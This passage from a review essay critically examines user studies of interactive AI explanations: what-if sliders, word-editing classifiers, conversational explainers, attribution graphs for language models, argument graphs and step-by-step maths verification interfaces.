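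The warning is reasonable, but the evidence is ambiguous. In the study, the important features were those most correlated with what defendants actually did, which may differ from those the classifier weighted most heavily. Someone who learned from the sliders that the classifier relied on age would seem to have picked the wrong feature. Race was among the three most correlated features in COMPAS, so naming it could also reflect an accurate reading of the data. Either way, an interface draws attention to race when it makes it easy to change a defendant's race and see how the prediction changes. This is useful for auditing the classifier but may do harm when someone is deciding about a defendant.

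A pilot study with 15 people suggests another reason for the lack of benefit. Participants tended to either ignore the editing tools or play with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers responded by adding a video demonstration and a reminder of how many cases each person had explored, but accuracy in the main experiment still didn't improve.

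### A quiz about university admissions

The best-known evidence for editing comes from the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues. They randomly assigned 199 people to five groups. Four groups each used a different interface, either static or interactive, with or without a bar chart of how an applicant's attributes added up to the decision. The control group saw only a list of the attributes. Everyone then answered 12 questions about what the algorithm would do.

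Some questions asked how raising an attribute's value would affect the decision, with the attribute's name hidden. This was a good precaution, because people can guess that better grades help an applicant without learning anything about the algorithm.

Adding the reported differences to the control group's averages gives these results:

| | Correct answers, of 12 | Self-rated understanding, of 7 | Minutes |
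|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.8 |
| Static, no chart | 5.18 | 4.98 | 5.9 |
| Static, with chart | 5.97 | 5.00 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, no chart | 6.94 | 5.34 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with chart | 7.50 | 5.39 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interaction added 2.06 correct answers and 4.75 minutes. Between matching versions in the table, the gain is smaller, about 1.8 answers without the chart and 1.5 with it, for a little over 4 extra minutes. Their regression seems to give larger figures because it counts the control group as static users without a chart. Its baseline of 4.88 correct answers lies between the averages of those two groups. The smaller gains are still more than three times their approximate standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The gain in self-rated understanding is less certain, because it shrinks from 0.51 to less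 than 0.4 in the same comparison.

None of the interfaces significantly changed people's trust in the algorithm. Some participants disliked the idea of an algorithm deciding admissions, no matter how well they understood how it worked.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interaction. Static users saw 20 applicants, any two of whom probably differed in several attributes, so it was hard to tell which attribute had changed the decision. An interactive user could change one attribute and keep the other 14 fixed. A static page could give the same advantage by showing pairs of applicants who differ in a single attribute.

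Cheng and colleagues' description of the timing implies that the interface stayed open during the quiz. If it did, interactive users could have entered an applicant from a question and read off the answer. Few can have done this consistently, because they still got about five of the 12 questions wrong. But even occasional lookups would make the quiz partly a test of using the tool.

### Correcting the classifier's words

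*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that lets users change the classifier itself. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into "hockey" and "baseball". It shows which words favour each topic and how the number of messages in each folder affects the prediction. Users can add words, remove them, or drag a bar to make a word count for more. Dragging up the hockey bar for "goalie", for example, has the same effect as adding extra occurrences of "goalie" to the hockey messages the classifier learned from. Arrows then show which predictions became more or less confident.

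The researchers gave 40 people EluciDebug and 37 people a version without explanations, in which they could only label whole messages. Both groups worked for 30 minutes. On a test about how the classifier made its predictions, the EluciDebug group scored 15.8 out of 24, against 10.4 for the other group. The EluciDebug group also rated the program as more helpful and didn't report a significantly higher workload.

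This comparison is weaker evidence for interaction than the one by Cheng and colleagues. The control group had neither the explanations nor the tools for editing words, so the explanations alone could account for the EluciDebug group's higher scores. The test also favoured the EluciDebug group, because only that group could consult a chart of important words while answering. Questions about words with no obvious link to a topic accounted for 4 points of the 5.4-point gap, and the chart would have helped people identify those words. Even the EluciDebug group averaged 1.8 points out of 8 on questions about folder size.

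The effects on the classifier are more convincing. With the program's usual short list of words, people who could edit words produced a more accurate classifier than the control group, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed messages and false alarms) of 0.85 against 0.77. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained both groups' classifiers on every word, the control group, which had labelled about four times as many messages, scored higher, with 0.94 against 0.87. Editing words was an efficient way to correct a classifier when few labelled messages were available, but correcting a classifier is different from understanding it.

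### Asking questions instead of moving sliders

A user who doesn't know which feature to edit might find it easier to ask questions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications. For each one, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time.

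One group saw only the advice. A second could open five kinds of explanation from a dashboard, including a what-if tool. The other three groups got the same explanations through a chatbot. In the first chatbot version, users chose from set questions. The second version also referred to the features users had named as their reasons. In the third, users could type anything to a chatbot based on GPT-4, a large language model.

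| Help | Accuracy | Agreement with AI | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% | 34 |
| Chatbot, set questions | 67% | 89% | 23% | 52 |
| Chatbot, user's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 11% | 62 |

Accuracy didn't differ significantly, but every kind of explanation made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. The GPT-4 group did this most, significantly more than the dashboard group. The percentages are imprecise because each person saw only about three AI mistakes and had first judged only some of those cases correctly. Even so, the drop from 57 per cent is too large and consistent to dismiss.

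He and colleagues say in their abstract that conversation gave people a better understanding than the dashboard, but their hypothesis test found no significant improvement. The one objective measure compared the features people named as their reasons with SHAP's ranking, and the GPT-4 group did significantly worse on it than the other groups with explanations. This measure is imperfect because it gives a lower score to someone who sensibly ignores a feature the AI overrates.

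The experiment compared ways of steering but had no group with static explanations, so it can't show whether steering is better than reading. The rise in over-reliance may come from explanations in general. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people given explanations they could only read also relied on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and that their accuracy hardly changed.

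*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), the closest controlled comparison from 2026, concerns how people read explanations. It used curves showing how one applicant's predicted chance of a credit increase varies as a single feature changes. A user could trace the same curve by dragging a slider from one end to the other. In interviews with nine people, participants took the curves as evidence of which features were most important. That inference is unsafe. In the network with *job* and *address*, for example, both curves would be flat for a defendant with neither.

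Access to further explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, didn't reliably correct such misreadings. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that explains why a conclusion doesn't follow and offers an explanation that answers the question. In an experiment with 316 people, it significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. Some of the benefit may come from the warning itself, which a caption under the curve could also give. But the interviews suggest that people can read every prediction in a what-if tool correctly and still draw the wrong general conclusion, a risk that accuracy scores don't capture.

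### Why the results conflict

The most likely reason that editing helped in the admissions quiz but not with defendants is that Cheng and colleagues asked what the algorithm would do, while Liu and colleagues asked what the defendant had done. Someone who could predict the ICPSR classifier's every answer would still be right about only 68.4 per cent of familiar cases and 55 per cent of unfamiliar ones if they copied it. To do better, they would also have to know when it was wrong. A what-if edit can't reveal that directly, because it shows how the classifier would respond to a different defendant, not how any defendant would behave.

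Researchers have tested this account, but only with static explanations. The fat-content experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that the best explanation for predicting an AI's decision can differ from the best one for deciding with its help. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues gave 236 people both kinds of task with house prices. Some participants saw the ranges of feature values that would lead to a different prediction, which is much of what a slider would show. When they could see the AI's price and this explanation, they estimated the true price better than people with no explanation. But they were not significantly better at predicting the AI's price later without help. Satisfaction also doesn't always match performance. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people with explanations they could act on made the smallest errors, but satisfaction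 didn't differ significantly between groups.

None of these researchers gave both kinds of test to people using interactive and static versions of the same explanation. Those who ran the experiment about defendants could have done this by adding the admissions quiz.

Differences between tasks explain less. Liu and colleagues ran the same design three times and found no gain in accuracy from interaction in any task, though the task did affect whether people found interaction useful. The task may matter more for static explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that written explanations from a language model raised accuracy on law-school logic questions from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent, compared with the AI's answer alone. Explanations gave no significant benefit on visual puzzles. The two experiments also used different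 AI models, so the task may not be the only cause of the difference.

Prior beliefs could also matter. Some pilot participants in Liu and colleagues' study rejected patterns that contradicted their intuitions, such as a link between violent offences and complying with the terms of release. People have no such intuitions about an unnamed attribute in an admissions quiz. None of these studies varied prior beliefs while keeping the interface the same.

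Extra time is the hardest explanation to rule out for the admissions result, because interactive users spent over 50% longer than static users. Extra time isn't enough to improve decisions. In the experiments on defendants and biographies, people with interactive explanations took about 12 minutes and the others about 7, but they were no more accurate. The GPT-4 group in the loan experiment also spent the longest without becoming more accurate. But more time could still help people learn an algorithm's rules. Kulesza and colleagues fixed the time at 30 minutes, but their groups had different information.

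If people spend longer with an interactive tool because it holds their attention, the extra time is part of its benefit. But a designer might get the same result by asking people who use a static version to keep reading. Researchers could test this by repeating the admissions experiment with ten minutes for everyone and giving the static group pairs of applicants who differ in only one attribute.

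## Clickable graphs for language models

A language model writes by choosing one token, or piece of text, at a time. Each choice resembles a classifier's prediction with thousands of possible labels, so researchers can draw a graph of what supported it, much as they can for a prediction of a news article's topic. Researchers have also built interactive graphs of the statements and step-by-step solutions that language models write.

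The nodes in these graphs stand for different things, even when the graphs look alike. Only an attribution graph depicts the computation that produced the model's answer. For the sum 36 + 59, it shows features inside the model, such as one that responds to numbers ending in 6. ArgLLM-App, a web application for assessing claims, would show sentences for and against "36 + 59 = 95". iGraph, an interface for checking solutions to maths problems, would show the quantities 36, 59 and 95.

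| | Attribution graph | ArgLLM-App | iGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | Feature inside the model | Written statement | Quantity in a written solution |
| Arrow | Numerical influence | Support or attack | Arithmetic operation |
| What users can do | Select a feature to see its inputs and outputs | Change confidence scores, add statements | Step through the solution |
| Test with users | None reported | None reported | 125 students in four groups |

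### Features inside the model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic built attribution graphs. They first trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the language model's layers of neurons. The transcoder has up to tens of millions of units, called features, but only about a hundred are active for any one token. When they replaced the layers of neurons in an 18-layer model with the largest transcoder trained for it, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

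To explain the model's output on a particular prompt, they add an error term wherever the imitation differs from the original model. They also freeze the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features for saying that word's first letter, which then feed features for saying "DAG".

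The strength of an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is *s*'s activation multiplied by the weight between them:

*A*ₛ→ₜ = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛ→ₜ

This is the product that the simplest DAX graphs use to distinguish support from attack. The arrows into a feature also add up to its total input, so they behave like supporters and attackers even though Ameisen and colleagues don't call them that. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, features for basketball support the answer "basketball" and attack "football". Unlike a DAX, the graph isn't a tree, so a feature can send arrows to many others without needing a separate copy for each route to the output.

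Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program scores each node by its influence on the output along every route, then keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of that influence. Because the program ignores plus and minus signs, strong attackers survive as easily as strong supporters. For another acronym, keeping less of the influence had these effects:

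| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, as opposed to error terms or pruned nodes. This figure would have been useful for the DAX news display, which doesn't show how much the hidden filters matter. The 55-node graph is also fairly small, since many graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows after pruning.

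### What a click shows

The interface lets a researcher select a feature and trace the arrows into and out of it. To name the feature, the researcher looks at texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. The name is still a guess, as it is for a word cloud, but it is based on more evidence.

The researcher can also group several features into one box. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues generally group features only if their effects on later nodes have the same sign. This avoids a weakness of SpArX, which can merge a supporter with an attacker and lose both. The team tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed.

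The graphs' designers had an unusual chance to check their labels for addition, because they could plot how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots showed that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from example texts alone. For example, they thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the wrong one fits 32 + 53. If the designers make such mistakes with arithmetic, other users will probably make more with vaguer subjects.

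Clicking through the graph also can't show why the model attended to one token and not another, because Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention. They gave a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly answered "B", for 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

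By default, the graph also omits attacks that succeed completely. It shows only active features, so if one feature switches another off completely, the second disappears. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that a familiar name suppresses. When the model answers a question about a famous person, the graph would omit this attack.

### Testing the arrows

A researcher can check an arrow by changing a feature's value in the original model and observing the effect. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

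Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. This is a much better test of faithfulness than deep-fidelity, which only compares explanations of similar inputs. Still, the responses of the corrected imitation and the original model grew less alike several layers after a change. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the method used to make these changes almost guarantees that the next feature along an arrow will respond as predicted. The real test is whether the effects further along match the graph.

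Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made this kind of experiment available to outside researchers. They can generate graphs for some openly available models, explore and label them on the website Neuronpedia, and change feature values to see how the output changes. Changing a feature is more direct than editing the input because the user alters the node the graph marks as important and keeps the prompt the same.

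Neither Ameisen and colleagues nor Anthropic reports an experiment on whether people who use attribution graphs get better at predicting a model's behaviour. The evidence that the graphs are useful comes from researchers' own case studies, which show that experts can use them to discover and check mechanisms. The case studies don't show how many people could do this or how much the clicking helped. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs take considerable time and effort to understand.

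Other researchers are trying to use language models for some of this work. *ADAG* (2026) notes that even a correct circuit needs a lot of work before people can read it, and presents a system that groups features automatically and uses a language model to describe the groups and check the descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling of individual features for the same reason. Automatic labels could make the graphs practical for non-specialists, but they would be less able than specialists to notice a wrong label.

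### Statements that users can overrule

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents an interface in which the arguments are ordinary sentences. The user enters a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030". A language model writes statements for and against it and, if the user wants, further statements for and against those. The program prompts the model for a confidence rating for each statement, and a fixed formula combines the ratings into a final confidence in the claim.

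DF-QuAD is one of the available formulas. Suppose the claim starts at 0.5, with one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.6. The supporter is ahead by 0.2, so the claim moves a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.6. If the user thinks the supporter is weak and drags its slider down to 0.4, the attacker is ahead by 0.2, so the claim moves a fifth of the way from 0.5 towards 0 and ends at 0.4. If 0.5 is the dividing line, the verdict changes from true to false.

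Users can also add their own supporting and attacking arguments, upload documents for the model to draw on, or make changes through a chat window. These altering interactions change the decision as well as the explanation.

The graph is completely faithful to the last stage of the decision because the program calculates the verdict from it. But it doesn't show why the language model wrote those statements or gave one of them a confidence of 0.8. ProtoArgNet's graph has a similar limit. In ArgLLM-App, a user who moves the sliders learns how the formula responds, but little about how the language model would judge another claim.

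Corrections also don't carry over to other claims. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) notes that contesting this kind of system affects only a single input and output. Someone who corrects a misunderstanding about EU membership rules in the Ukraine debate might have to correct it again for Moldova.

Dejl and colleagues report no user study in their short paper. They limit the generated graph to two levels below the claim to avoid overloading people, but it can still be large. With four supporters and four attackers for every statement, the graph has 8 statements on the first level and 64 on the second. Including the claim, that makes 73 nodes, as many as in the DAX tree for the "Business" article, and each node is a sentence the user has to read.

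A study of ArgLLM-App would also have to distinguish changes that make the program's decisions more accurate from changes that only make them match the user's opinion. A user who is sure that Ukraine will join can keep adding supporting arguments until the program gives the same answer. This corrects a mistake if the user is right and creates one otherwise, but the final graph would look equally well argued either way.

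### Checking solutions to maths problems

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a graph with users and found a clear benefit. Two of the researchers had also worked on the CHM-Corr++ study, which found no clear benefit from letting people steer a bird classifier.

The problems were school maths. One asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. In iGraph, "10 tiles" and "6 inches" would lead to "60 inches", then to "5 feet". The same steps for the length would give 10 feet, and multiplying the two would give an area of 50 square feet. If a solution wrongly converted 60 inches to 6 feet, the mistake would be in the step between those two neighbouring nodes.

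Zhou and colleagues gave each student one of four formats:

- Plain text set out the solution in ordinary paragraphs.
- Interactive text divided the same kind of solution into steps and highlighted the important quantities.
- Interactive code presented each step as a line of simplified program code.
- iGraph drew the solution as a diagram from left to right, with some text underneath.

The study recruited 129 undergraduates from two American universities and excluded four who averaged under 20 seconds or over 400 seconds per question. Each student checked ten solutions of four to seven steps. One solution was right, and each of the other nine contained a different type of planted error, such as a missing step or the wrong unit. Students marked each solution as right or wrong and had to identify the faulty step in any they marked wrong.

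| | Plain text | Interactive text | Interactive code | iGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

After a correction for multiple comparisons, all three interactive formats beat plain text on both accuracy measures. The evidence is strongest for iGraph (p = 0.003 for judging solutions and p < 0.001 for finding the step) and only just significant for interactive text (p = 0.047 and 0.045).

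The percentages for judging solutions can be misleading because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution as wrong without reading it would have scored 90 per cent, which is higher than any group's average. A format could therefore raise scores just by making students more suspicious.

Students with iGraph did at least accept fewer wrong solutions. With plain text, the average of 73.5 per cent means that students accepted between 18 per cent of the wrong solutions, if nobody accepted the one right solution, and 29 per cent, if everybody did. The same calculation for iGraph gives between 5 and 16 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, so over-reliance was lower with iGraph however students judged the right solution. But because each student saw only one right solution, the study can't establish whether those with iGraph also rejected more good work.

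Zhou and colleagues kept the test to ten solutions because they wanted to include all nine types of error without tiring the students. They could have given each student five correct solutions and five wrong ones, and varied the error types between students.

Finding the faulty step is a more informative measure, because distrusting every solution doesn't help people do it. Someone who guessed would pick the right step only 14 to 25 per cent of the time. The 19-point gap between plain text and iGraph is therefore good evidence that something about iGraph helps people check a solution.

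The results on speed are much weaker. Zhou and colleagues say in their abstract that interactive interfaces led to faster responses, but no two formats differed significantly in response time. They also print the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judging solutions, finding the faulty step and response time. Three different sets of data would almost never give identical values, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The comparisons between pairs of formats are more useful here because they have their own values.

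### Whether the clicking caused the gain

Interaction was not the only difference between iGraph and plain text. Unlike plain text, all three interactive formats placed the problem beside the solution, summarised the important quantities and gave each variable its own colour. Any of these features could help someone notice, without clicking, that a 6 in the problem had become an 8 in the solution.

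In iGraph, users interacted mainly by pressing buttons to move forwards and backwards through the steps. Because these buttons reveal the graph in stages, a fair control would have been easy to make by showing the finished graph on one page with the same colours, summary and layout, but no group saw such a graph.

The interactive text format had the colours, summary and step buttons but no graph, and it didn't differ significantly from iGraph in how many solutions students judged correctly. So the study doesn't clearly show that the graph mattered. Interactive code was the only format that didn't limit the display to one step at a time, and its scores were about the same as those for interactive text. This suggests that hiding later steps may not matter much either. All three formats shared features that a static page could also have, including the layout, summary and colours.

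Zhou and colleagues recorded every click but don't report whether students who used the buttons more found more errors. That comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, since a student might step backwards out of care or confusion. Of the students who used iGraph, 97 per cent rated the step-by-step display neutral or positive, and 85 per cent did so for each of the layout, summary and colours. Including neutral ratings may overstate how many students liked the features, and the ratings don't show which feature improved accuracy.

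*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and Wallinger, 2025) found a similar benefit for the long reasoning that some language models write before they answer. People understood the reasoning more accurately, and with less perceived effort, from either of two interactive visualisations than from the raw text. But ReTrace also sorts the reasoning into categories before displaying it, so the added structure could explain the gain.

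The contrast with the bird study probably has more to do with the task than with the type of interaction. A maths solution contains everything a person needs to check it, and undergraduates can do school arithmetic, so a clearer layout helps them use what they already know. In the bird study, even clearly presented matches between patches of two birds aren't enough to identify the species.

This also limits what iGraph can teach people about a language model. The errors came from a dataset of deliberately flawed solutions, which a language model then converted into the four formats. A student who finds a planted error has understood the solution but may not know which problems the model itself would get wrong. Even when a model writes its own solution, the quantities it shows may not reflect how it reached the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found that the model they studied added 36 and 59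 by working out the last digit and the rough size of the sum along separate paths, and an iGraph of the sum would show neither path.

### How often people open optional evidence

Hidden details can help only the people who open them. Many people given clickable concepts to help them tell sparrows apart never clicked. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found much more clicking among 208 people recruited online for a fact-checking task.

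Each participant saw eight claims, such as one that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. A language model labelled each claim true or false and gave a level of certainty. Half of the labels were wrong. Two boxes on the screen opened the documents the model had based its answer on. One group also saw a written explanation of the label, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Participants then chose between using the model's answer and doing more research.

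Most participants (64 per cent) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier experiments with links to outside websites, people clicked only 10 to 28 per cent of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that people clicked more in their study partly because the documents opened on the same page. The instructions also pointed out the boxes, and participants had up to five minutes for each claim, so they had more encouragement to click than most chatbot users get.

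A written explanation made people less likely to look further. Without one, 83 per cent opened everything, compared with 57 per cent of those shown an explanation of the label and 55 per cent of those shown an explanation of the uncertainty. Designers of argument graphs face a similar trade-off, because a first screen that seems complete gives people less reason to click.

The explanations made no significant difference to over-reliance. People used the model's wrong answers 32 per cent of the time with the uncertainty explanation, 39 per cent with the explanation of the label and 36 per cent with neither. They used its right answers 73 per cent of the time.

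Sun (2026), one of the researchers, includes the study in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, with a further analysis of people who relied on the documents. Sun reports that people agreed with the model in 50 per cent of cases when they said they had used the evidence, and in 64 per cent when they hadn't. Sun suggests that access to evidence may reduce over-reliance.

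That is plausible, but it can't be shown from this study because every group had access to the documents. Lower agreement could mean that people rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones. People who already doubted the model may also have been more likely to check. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A stronger test would compare documents that people must open, documents already open on the page, and no documents.

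Clickable evidence might help people who never click it. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources, although they opened the links only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Seeing a source's name may have been enough to make people rely less on those answers.

The high rate of clicking may not carry over to graphs of hidden units or features. In a pilot for the fact-checking study, people focused so much on the documents that they often ignored the model's answer and explanation. The researchers then added the time limit and asked whether people would use the model's answer, rather than whether the claim was true. Someone who wants to know whether tea bags are harmful has an obvious reason to open a document about tea bags, but much less reason to open a feature inside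 the model.
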